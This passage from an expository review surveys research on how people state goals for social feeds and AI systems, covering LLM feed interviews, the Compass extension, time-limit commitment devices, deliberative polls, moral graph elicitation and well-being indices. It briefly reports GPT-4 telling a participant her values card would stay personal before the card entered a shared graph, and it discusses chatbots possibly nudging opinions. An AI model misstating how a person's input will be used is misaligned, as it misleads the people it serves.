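Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, settings correlated only moderately with answers to the values questionnaire (0.39 on average). A person may value humility without wanting to read about it, so platforms still have to ask people what they want in their feeds, even with data on their values.

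### An interview about the feed

People who have to describe a social media feed in their own words tend to name a topic and stop. One participant in a study of custom feeds asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours, forgot to name any sports, and got mostly soccer. In that study, *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the "articulation gap" and try to close it by having a language model interview people.

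The interviewer asks first what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then what makes a post good or bad, such as its tone or use of sources. After each answer, the person rates the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The system turns the conversation into a written specification that the person can correct. Someone who had asked only for unbiased, well-sourced news got a page of rules. Posts that summarised verified facts, added brief background and linked to a good source would score between 0.8 and 1.0. Rumours presented as fact would score 0, and posts in capital letters would lose points.

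A language model then applies the specification in two passes, first removing irrelevant or excluded posts and then scoring the rest. When the researchers did both in one pass, posts on excluded topics could still score highly because they met the other criteria.

In the experiment, 400 participants in the United States each wrote a description of a feed without help. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to an interview or to writing a second description with guidance on the same points the interviewer would raise. The system built both feeds from a pool of up to 20,000 posts on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, and participants compared the feeds without labels.

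| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Writing with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Both groups had a second attempt, so practice alone doesn't explain the interview's advantage. The improvement in the posts was modest. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, up from 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, down from 28%.

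People who had been interviewed also rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made them more exacting. This fits the evidence that people often construct preferences while answering. One sports fan's first description named only two teams, but when asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some excitement, the fan replied "factual" and marked it as essential. The interviewer may have uncovered this preference or helped to create it.

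More detail can also make a feed worse. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive. A *Star Wars* fan got posts unrelated to *Star Wars*, probably because too few posts met all the extra conditions and the main one counted for less. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could invite people to ask for posts that didn't exist. Showing people a sample of the results during the interview might avoid this.

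### Prompts while people scroll

An interview happens once, but people keep clicking every day, and each click can pull the feed back towards old habits. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name that asks people about their goals while they use YouTube's short videos. A user enters a topic and marks it "See More" or "Avoid", and a language model expands the topic into a list of what it covers. When it is unclear whether a video belongs, Compass asks the user on the spot and updates the list. If the user dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It also shows occasional summaries of what the person has been watching.

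Compass has no access to YouTube's ranking, so it changes the feed through a browser extension. If fewer than 6% of the videos over two days match a "See More" preference, the extension opens a background tab, searches for matching videos, and plays and likes them. YouTube's algorithm then treats this as the user's own behaviour. If that doesn't work quickly enough, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed directly. It also deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user reaches them.

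The method converts a stated preference into fake behavioural data. This is an ingenious way to influence a system that learns only from behaviour, but anyone who later studied the log would see apparent interest in videos that nobody had watched.

Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, recruited through personal contacts. Eight used Compass. The other seven could set the same kinds of preferences, but had to remember to open a separate page to revise them or realign their feed.

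| Average per person | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Compass users also gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but those differences were not significant. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real effect on time well spent. The increase in matching videos mostly shows that the extension worked, since it added some of them itself. There was no significant difference in how many unwanted videos people saw.

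The clearest finding is that people rarely revised their goals without a prompt. The seven people with the separate page made one refinement in total over ten days, and one of them forgot that the system existed.

Compass users mostly asked for subjects, such as the history of the Beatles or restaurants in New York. They seldom set goals about how they used the feed, such as watching less compulsively or seeing a wider range of things. Barua and colleagues attribute this to prompts that draw attention to whatever is on the screen, so learning that someone wants to stop watching at eleven would require a different question.

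### Written instructions in practice

Some platforms already let users state their goals in words. In December 2025, Instagram began letting users in the United States type in topics they wanted to see more or less of in its short videos. In February 2026, Threads, which Meta also owns, began letting users change their feed for three days by writing a request that begins "Dear Algo". Bluesky gives users more freedom because outsiders can build whole feeds for it. Popowski and colleagues report that people can choose from tens of thousands of these feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. But most people adopt a feed that someone else has designed, and very few build their own.

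AI assistants take broader instructions. Since 2023, for example, ChatGPT users have been able to save a description of themselves and how they want the assistant to respond. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries who were asked to imagine giving an AI model a set of core principles.

Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of answers. Most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. People also distinguished what the assistant should do by default from what it should do if asked, which a thumbs-up on a single response can't show.

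The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as what came readily to mind rather than the product of deep reflection. The answers were also hard to interpret. When two researchers independently sorted a sample by the values expressed, they agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A model that turns a few sentences into a specification faces the same ambiguity, so it should show people its interpretation before acting on it.

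### Do people do what they say they want?

People may ask for documentaries and then watch something else. In *Mixing Virtue and Vice* (1999), Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman had people choose films to watch the same day or on later dates. People were more likely to choose a highbrow film for a later date.

Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009). They followed customers of an online DVD rental company for four months. Customers kept "should" films, such as documentaries, for longer than "want" films, such as action films. They were also more likely to return two films out of order if the one they rented first was more of a "should" film. This effect was small, adding about 1.3 percentage points to a base rate of 12%. It is also unclear why customers kept a film for longer,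 since they may have been avoiding it or saving it for an evening when they had time to concentrate. But the difference shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that some of them learned to predict what they would watch.

Research on intentions gives a rough idea of the gap between what people intend and what they do. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found that intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. That figure may overstate their influence, because people often intend to do what they already do. Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, which suggests that goals do affect behaviour, but that behaviour changes less than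 intentions do.

A gap between someone's stated goal and their behaviour doesn't alone show which is the better guide to what they want. If goals always matched behaviour, asking about them would add little information. If a goal never affects what someone does, even when acting on it would be easy, they may only like the idea of having it. A more informative test is whether people will give something up now to make themselves follow the goal later.

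### Limits that people set for themselves

In economics, a commitment device is a restriction that people place on their own future choices. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that used one with about 2,000 American adults, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. All of them installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

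A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. The delay lets someone like the night-scroller decide before they are tempted.

Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, yet 78% of the group set limits strict enough to affect their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day on the six apps than people who had no access to limits. The effect declined only slightly in that time, so novelty is unlikely to explain it. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks.

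This is better evidence than a survey answer because people had to live with their choice, and they valued the restriction enough to give up money for it. The effects were also larger for those who had said at the start that they wanted to use their phones less, so their stated goals predicted something about their behaviour.

A separate part of the experiment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. During the three weeks of payments, they cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who were never paid, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. Use is therefore partly habit, and a person who manages to follow a goal for a while may find it easier to continue.

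Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes they measured because it includes habits that build up over time, and it depends on the model's assumptions. According to *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single time limit for everyone would therefore be pointless for many people and too lenient for some.

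The participants had chosen to join a study of phone use and were not representative of American adults. The surveys also guided them through setting limits to match the use they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without this help. A limit shows only that someone wants less of an app, not what they would like to do with the time.

### Why so few people use the controls

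On real platforms, people rarely state goals even when they can. At the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, most companies reported that no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. Workshop participants thought generative AI might help, because it would let people explain what they want in ordinary language. But they doubted that people who won't tap a button would write full sentences.

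The experiment with time limits suggests that people are not simply content with what they get. Before it began, only about a quarter of participants expressed an interest in setting limits, yet 89% of those who were offered the feature used it. Whether people use such controls seems to depend largely on whether somebody brings the choice to their attention and helps them make it. One platform at the workshop increased the use of its controls up to tenfold by, for example, prompting people or making a control easier to find.

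Defaults have an even larger effect. An internal Meta document from 2021, which became public in a court case, compared two ways of offering an option to hide "like" counts. When people had to switch the option on, 0.72% hid the counts, compared with 35% who left them hidden when it was on from the start.

When hiding like counts was the default, 65% of people turned them back on, so they presumably wanted to see them. When showing the counts was the default, 0.72% hid them. If the two groups were alike, the remaining 34% or so would have kept whichever setting Meta gave them, so we can't tell from either group's choices how many people really want to hide the counts. Bernheim and Rangel's stability rule would assign these people no preference, because their choice changes with the default. Some of them may not care, but others may never have found the setting, or may have meant to change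 it and not got round to it.

A designer can't avoid this problem by staying neutral, because every feed needs an initial setting. Asking every new user to choose would reduce the influence of the default, but they would have to choose before they knew how the feed would affect them. A platform could also make a goal-based feed the default and let people leave it, but it would then have to guess the goal.

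Feedback from the few people who use controls can improve ranking for everyone else. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as taps on the "X" in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%. This helps with content that most people dislike, but a platform can't use it to find out that Dana wants to learn to cook.

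### Goals that go stale, and goals from elsewhere

Stated goals can go out of date. Someone who asks for more videos about training for a marathon may not want them after the race. If Dana stops watching cooking lessons, she may have lost interest, or she may still want to learn but keep giving in to gossip videos. Her viewing log would look the same in both cases. A system that drops goals without asking when people stop acting on them will drop the ones they need the most help with. If it never drops any, it will keep prompting people about interests they no longer have.

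Giving goals an expiry date, as Threads does, avoids the second error but means asking people again. Three days may suit an interest in a football tournament, but learning to love classical music takes much longer, and the student will be bored for most of that time. For aspirations, it would be better to ask at sensible intervals, and not at moments when people are tempted. Compass reminds people of their preferences and shows what it has done about them, but ten days is too short to see how well this works as people's lives change.

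A stated goal may also have come from someone else. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, examine how stories, images and advertisements influence what people can imagine becoming. People consider only a few of the futures open to them, and the ones they see frequently tend to come to mind more easily and seem more attainable. Media have always had this influence, but Fazelpour and Magnani argue that AI systems may have more of it, because they adapt to each person and try to persuade them in private conversations that nobody else can criticise. A few companies control these systems, so the same narrow set of ideals could also reach a great many people. Fazelpour and Magnani's argument is conceptual, and they stress that the effect depends on the person and the setting.

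The systems in this section have this kind of influence on a small scale. Popowski and colleagues' interviewer offers examples with many of its questions, and Compass suggests goals based on what people have watched. Its users added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed. These suggestions help people who can't think what to ask for, but they favour goals that resemble past viewing or that a language model can easily propose. A designer could record which goals a person volunteered and which the system suggested, and later ask about the suggested ones again in an open question. These steps would not reveal an ideal that Dana absorbed from years of advertising, because she would volunteer it as her own.

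## Deliberative feedback

An ordinary survey records the opinion someone already has, or forms in the few seconds it takes to answer. In deliberation, before answering, people get information and time to think, are asked for their reasons, and usually hear arguments from people who disagree. Their answers are then closer to considered preferences than to idealised desires.

The usual argument for the extra effort is that people have little reason to study a question when their answer will almost never change the outcome. Political scientists call this "rational ignorance", and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* argues that ordinary polls therefore record impressions of headlines and sound bites. Someone who rates one video among millions also has little reason to think the rating through.

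It is less clear which part of deliberation changes people's attitudes. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer on citizens' juries, whose members changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions. But people who think alone tend to collect arguments for what they already believe, which is a reason to involve others.

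### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think about an issue if it had a proper chance to consider it. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of projects in public participation, the first one took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people spent two days on policies against crime. The procedure has changed little since:

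1. The organisers draw a random, representative sample, typically of 200 to 300 people.
2. Everyone answers a questionnaire on the issue.
3. The organisers send out briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups with a trained moderator, and put the groups' questions to experts who disagree with each other.
5. Everyone answers the same questionnaire again.

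Nobody asks the groups to agree. The result is the change between the two questionnaires, ideally minus the change in a control group that did not deliberate. If average support for a tax rises from 5.0 to 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10 among participants, and from 5.0 to 5.3 in the control group, deliberation accounts for a rise of 0.7. The average can also stay the same when everyone changes their mind, for example if half the participants go up by two points and half go down by two.

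Moderators may not express opinions, call for a show of hands, add information or correct false statements. The ban on corrections keeps them from taking sides, but it also means that a false claim stands unless the briefing, an expert or another participant contradicts it.

Since 2018, software has taken over much of the moderator's job. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the platform they built at Stanford, on which groups of 8 to 15 people talk by video without a human moderator. The software runs a visible queue of speakers, shows arguments from the briefing when they are relevant, and prompts people who have said little. Some prompts privately suggest an argument the group has neglected.

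More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025. Several of the larger polls were about technology. One on generative AI in 2023 had 1,602 participants in four countries, and one on advanced AI and wearable AI devices in November 2025 had 600 participants in India and the United States. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence people's views.

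### Models that vote on people's behalf

An algorithm that decides particular cases needs more than the average opinions a poll produces. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried to address this at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. An algorithm had to choose which organisation received each donation. Sending food to the nearest one saves driving, but may leave others with less than their share.

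Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff took part in a series of studies. Each participant built a computer model of their own judgement, which could rank the possible recipients of any donation. Each model's ranking then counted as a vote under the Borda rule, which with three options gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The staff received the result as a recommendation, with an explanation.

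Suppose three models rank a nearby school first, a shelter second and a distant pantry third, and two models rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the school third. If an option gets one point for each option ranked below it, the shelter wins with 7 points to the school's 6 and the pantry's 2, although three of the five models rank the school above the shelter. If the pantry were closed that day, the school would win by 3 points to 2. So the recommendation depends on the voting rule and the list of options as well as what people believe.

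Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. When Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm on past donations, it spread food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. But Lee and colleagues found that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed, as the evidence on constructed preferences would suggest.

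*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) studies AI systems built from models that different people contribute, and suggests a successor to this idea. Each model could rank the options in a decision, and the Borda rule could combine the rankings. The researchers have not tried this, and they ran their own test systems centrally.

### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted guidance for a chatbot on divisive questions. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and offered them three questions a user might ask. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used.

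Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts from a narrow definition of a value. It is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, and regards as part of living well rather than as a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may look for a place that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy reflects a value. The method has five steps:

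1. The participant says what the chatbot should consider in its reply.
2. GPT-4 interviews the participant. If the participant offers a slogan, it asks about a time when they acted on the belief, or about someone they admire, and what that person would attend to.
3. GPT-4 summarises the answers on a "values card", which the participant can correct. The system merges cards that express the same value.
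4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants agree, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation.

A new value counts as "wiser" than an old one here only if it clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters, so that a person who has learned the new value no longer needs the old one in that situation.

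The arrows form the moral graph. To find the best values in it, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to votes from highly ranked items. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A. A count of votes gives A and D one each. With the usual settings, PageRank's original formula scores B at 0.15, A at 0.28 and D at 0.39, because some of A's support passes to D.

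Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a values card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The process also scored higher on questions about trust and representation than two comparison exercises, each with 300 people, in which participants wrote short statements and voted on them.

Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their own value had been placed, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said the placement was fair. An appendix describes the 89% as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own. The question doesn't support this stronger claim, because people can accept the result of a fair vote that they lost.

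The graph contained only one small loop, where people's judgements ran in a circle. This is weak evidence of shared moral reasoning, because the arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values, leaving few chances for a loop to appear. GPT-4 also chose the pairs and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants the same pair with the story reversed would be a simple test.

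### A dialogue that produces a personal reward model

A moral graph combines everyone's values, but people may disagree about what even a single word means. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people from the University of Waterloo to judge whether a simulated farmer behaved "respectfully" while picking apples on a small grid of orchards, each with its own owner. Between them, participants used 12 different criteria. One participant considered only whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, while three used seven criteria each.

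Blair and colleagues built a separate reward model for each person, meaning a program that scores the farmer's behaviour as that person would. They did it through a conversation:

1. Software sorts examples of the farmer's behaviour into groups and picks a typical one from each.
2. The participant says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which criteria the participant is using and suggests others they might consider. If this changes the participant's mind, they can go back and revise their judgements.
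4. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks the participant to judge it.
5. The whole conversation becomes the instructions for a language model, which then classifies new behaviour.

The system measures its uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". It asks about an example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, where its uncertainty is 0.9, rather than one with 0.95 and 0.05, where its uncertainty is 0.1.

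In a second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. After the conversation, participants in both studies labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers checked how well each method predicted labels it had not seen:

| Method | Respectful farming | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Labelled examples with reasons, but no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
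| Simple neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Simple neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The farming figures weight both types of answer equally, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue did best where people disagreed most, and it needed only four labelled examples per person. In the car study, where people agreed more, a simple network with 30 labels did far better than the dialogue. The language model was GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2025, so a current one might narrow the gap.

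The main result is harder to interpret because participants gave their labels after the dialogue, when a third of the farming group had already revised their judgements. Someone who has just explained that respect means staying in your own orchard may apply that rule more strictly. The dialogue may therefore have made people's judgements easier to predict as well as making the model better at predicting them. Collecting some labels before the dialogue, and more a few weeks later, would separate the two effects.

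### Reflection before a discussion

In a more recent experiment, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT had some participants talk to an AI before discussing a policy with other people. The 1,173 participants, all Americans, first read a neutral summary of one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that helped them set out their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

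Discussions after the chatbot scored higher on an index of giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than discussions after the video and 0.27 higher than those after writing alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random chatbot group would score higher than a random video group about 59% of the time.

The same language model acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so participants may have picked up a style that the model favours. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a model from another company and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement. The index measures how people argue and doesn't show whether they reach better conclusions.

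### Are changed answers better answers?

Deliberation changes people's answers. According to Gelauff and colleagues' summary of Fishkin's polls, participants often shift their policy preferences substantially, know more about the issues afterwards, and feel more empathy for people they disagree with. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study led by Philip Fernbach, who asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work. Participants discovered that they understood the policy less well than they had thought, and their views became less extreme.

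It is a good sign if participants know more after deliberating, but it doesn't prove that what they learned changed their views. A participant might learn how a tax works and then change their mind because they liked the person arguing for the tax. The evidence would be stronger if the people who learned most also changed their views most, and still held their new views months later.

There is less evidence on consistency. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which reflection made people's stated preferences more stable, and the food donation project made managers aware of contradictions. Consistency is also a limited test because there can be more than one way to achieve it, as with Savage's lottery choices.

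### Polarisation, briefings and moderators

Discussion could also make views worse. People who lean the same way tend to move further in that direction after talking together, an effect called group polarisation. One explanation is that they hear many new arguments for their own side and few against it.

Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, reply that deliberative polling neither biases nor polarises opinions. A random sample mixes people who disagree, and the briefing supplies arguments that a group might not think of. According to *DeliberationBench*, the process can bring opponents closer together on complex policy questions, rather than symbolic ones tied to people's identities. Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor and his colleagues, and it applies only to groups with the same safeguards.

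It is hard to form groups with opposing views when most people agree. Li and colleagues tried to put a supporter and an opponent in every group, but so many participants took the same side on funding for public broadcasting that 52.8% of those groups had no disagreement. Larger groups are more likely to include both views. If four in five people hold the same view, a random group of three will be unanimous about 52% of the time, and a random group of 12 about 7% of the time.

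Whoever writes the briefing also has influence, because they decide which arguments everyone will hear. According to Stanford News, the organisers of an American poll on nearly 50 proposals from the 2020 presidential campaign had an advisory group vet the arguments for and against each one. They avoided the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama". This helps people judge a proposal on its merits, but it also hides who supports it, which some would consider relevant. Stanford's organisers publish the material so that outsiders can look for bias. A control group can't reveal such bias, because it shows only the combined effect of the briefing and the rest of the deliberation. Giving two random halves of the sample different briefings would show how much the wording matters.

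Gelauff and colleagues report a Finnish trial that randomly assigned participants to deliberate with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or on Stanford's online platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The results of a trial in Nepal were mostly consistent with this. This suggests that human moderators were not driving the results of these polls, though software that decides which neglected arguments to suggest could still influence opinions.

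An AI that talks to each person alone has more room to steer them. Blair and colleagues found that the criteria their system suggested led several participants to redefine respect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to the chatbot changed their opinions straight afterwards, while the others changed theirs only after the group discussion. The writing group had answered similar questions, so the back-and-forth with the chatbot must have made the difference. It may have helped people think, or it may have nudged them despite the chatbot's instructions to stay neutral. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with chatbots from different companies and seeing whether opinions move in different directions.

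*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2024 study of AI mediation in which participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. That is reassuring about open pressure, but people may not notice a well-placed suggestion, so we can't tell from their reports alone whether the AI steered them.

Confident, fluent speakers can also persuade a group whether or not they are right. The Stanford platform limits this by capping each turn when others are waiting, at 45 seconds according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). Its designers also tried a queue that favoured people who had spoken less. This divided the time slightly more equally, but they preferred a simple queue that everyone could understand. Even with equal time, a good speaker can have more influence. The final questionnaire offers better protection because people answer it individually,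 so nobody has to contradict a persuasive participant in public.

### What it costs per person

Li and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour for sessions that averaged half an hour, plus a $2 bonus for the most active quarter, for an average of about $10.50 per person. The moral graph took a median of 15 minutes and about 35,000 tokens (word fragments that a language model reads or writes) per person. At the same hourly rate, that time would cost $5, plus computing.

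A deliberative poll takes longer. In the 2023 poll on generative AI, participants spent an average of about two hours in the discussion rooms, out of 3.8 hours scheduled. At $20 an hour, that time would cost about $40 per participant, before the costs of recruitment, preparation and experts. Meeting in person adds the costs of travel, accommodation, catering and moderator training. No platform could run a deliberative poll for every video, so deliberation suits questions whose answers apply widely and for a long time, such as a default setting or a rule about what an assistant may say.

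### One's own life and rules for everyone

Deliberation can also help with personal questions, though other people's views play a different role. If Dana, who watches celebrity gossip, discusses her evenings with a group, someone who took a cooking course can tell her what it was like. The decision remains hers even if everyone else would choose differently, and the group doesn't need to represent the public.

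A rule about how a chatbot should discuss abortion affects people who never took part in the deliberation, so it matters who did and how the organisers combined their views. This concern applies to only one of Blair and colleagues' two studies. A person's model of respect could sensibly guide their own assistant, but their model of whom a car should hit could not sensibly guide their own car, because pedestrians have as much at stake as the owner.

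Moral graph elicitation deliberately asks people about choices in their own lives and uses the answers to guide a chatbot for everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the best values for a machine may differ from those for a person in the same position, such as a therapist. They also publish an interview that shows how questions about a person's own life can get confused with questions about what a chatbot should do. A Christian participant began by calling abortion murder, then recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. GPT-4 wrote her a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

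She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. GPT-4 replied that the card was personal and would not guide the chatbot's conversations with other users. She refused again. She agreed only when GPT-4 asked her to think about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she repeated that she meant fellow Christians. The card then went into the shared graph.

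## Well-being measures

Someone can think hard about a goal, state it, reach it and still be no better off. Well-being surveys, which ask people how their lives are going, offer a way to find out. Researchers use three main kinds of question:

| Kind | What people judge | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Their life as a whole | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" |
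| Momentary affect | How they feel now, or felt during a recent episode | "How happy do you feel right now?" |
| Purpose or flourishing | Whether their life has meaning and is going well in several respects | Do you feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile"? |

The questions about satisfaction and worthwhile activities come from the United Kingdom's national statistics office. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports that the office began asking them in April 2011 in a household survey that reaches 200,000 adults a year. The same survey asks how happy and how anxious people felt the day before.

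Researchers collect momentary feelings in two ways. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random times of day to rate how they feel at that moment. In day reconstruction, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and rate their feelings during each one. The researcher then averages the ratings, giving longer episodes more weight. If Dana rates two hours of gossip at 3 out of 6 and half an hour of cooking at 5, her evening averages (2 × 3 + 0.5 × 5) / 2.5 = 3.4. The weighting accounts for the length of each episode, which people tend to neglect when they rate a whole session from memory.

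The measures can give different results for the same person. New parents may be tired and anxious for most of the day and still find their lives worthwhile. A company that wants to improve well-being therefore has to decide which kind to improve.

### People do not always choose the happier option

Economists often use answers to well-being questions as a stand-in for what people would choose if they knew the consequences. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this on 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and another that paid $140,000 but allowed six. Participants said which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

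The two answers matched 83% of the time on average across 13 such scenarios, ranging from well below 50% to above 95%. Predicted well-being was by far the best single predictor of choice, and life satisfaction predicted choices better than happiness did. The answers matched least often in scenarios that resembled the important decisions in students' own lives, such as choosing between a fun college and a highly selective one.

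The mismatches followed a pattern. With predicted well-being held constant, people leaned towards options they expected to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. They also chose the better-paid option more often than they predicted it would make them happier. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), the researchers doubt that social pressure explains this, since it would probably favour the lower-paid option.

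People may knowingly give up some happiness for other things they value. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has proposed another explanation, that people choosing between options give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to figures such as a salary. If Hsee is right, people's answers about happiness are a better guide than their choices. The survey can't settle which explanation is right, and its choices were hypothetical. But a system that maximised happiness would overrule both the person who gave too much weight to salary and the person who accepted tiring work to support a family.

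### Letting people set the weights

*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* offers a way to respect those other values. The researchers compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, including health, freedom, morality and the well-being of others. They then showed more than 4,600 Americans pairs of imaginary options that differed in how they rated on a few aspects, and asked which option each person preferred. Because the researchers varied the aspects at random, the choices revealed how much a small improvement in one was worth relative to another. These weights combine the answers to a well-being survey into an index:

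Change in index = weight₁ × change in aspect₁ + weight₂ × change in aspect₂ + …

Suppose a well-being index gives happiness a weight of 1, family relationships 1.2 and control over one's life 0.8 (these figures are invented). A new feed raises happiness by 3 points but lowers family relationships by 2 and control by 1. The index changes by 3 − 2.4 − 0.8 = −0.2. A survey that measured only happiness would show an improvement.

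In the study, happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights, but aspects of family life, security, values and freedom of choice had weights at least as large. When participants voted on policies for the whole country, they also gave a lot of weight to political rights and to compassion for people who struggle.

Benjamin and colleagues accept that their central assumption, that stated preferences measure true preferences without bias, is "surely wrong", but reply that the alternative is for experts to choose the weights. They add that abstract choices may bring out the preferences people want to have, which some would consider a better basis for judging welfare than everyday behaviour. The index's weights are also reliable only for small changes, and overlapping aspects, such as happiness and life satisfaction, can count the same improvement twice.

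### Why these answers rarely steer a feed

A platform can train a ranking model on answers about single videos, but it can't attribute an answer about life satisfaction to any one video. Someone who sees 100 videos a day and answers a monthly survey sees about 3,000 videos between surveys. In the same month they may have changed jobs or caught flu, and either could affect their answer more than everything they watched. The effects of a feed may also build up slowly, through lost sleep or neglected friends, and appear only after the company has changed the feed again.

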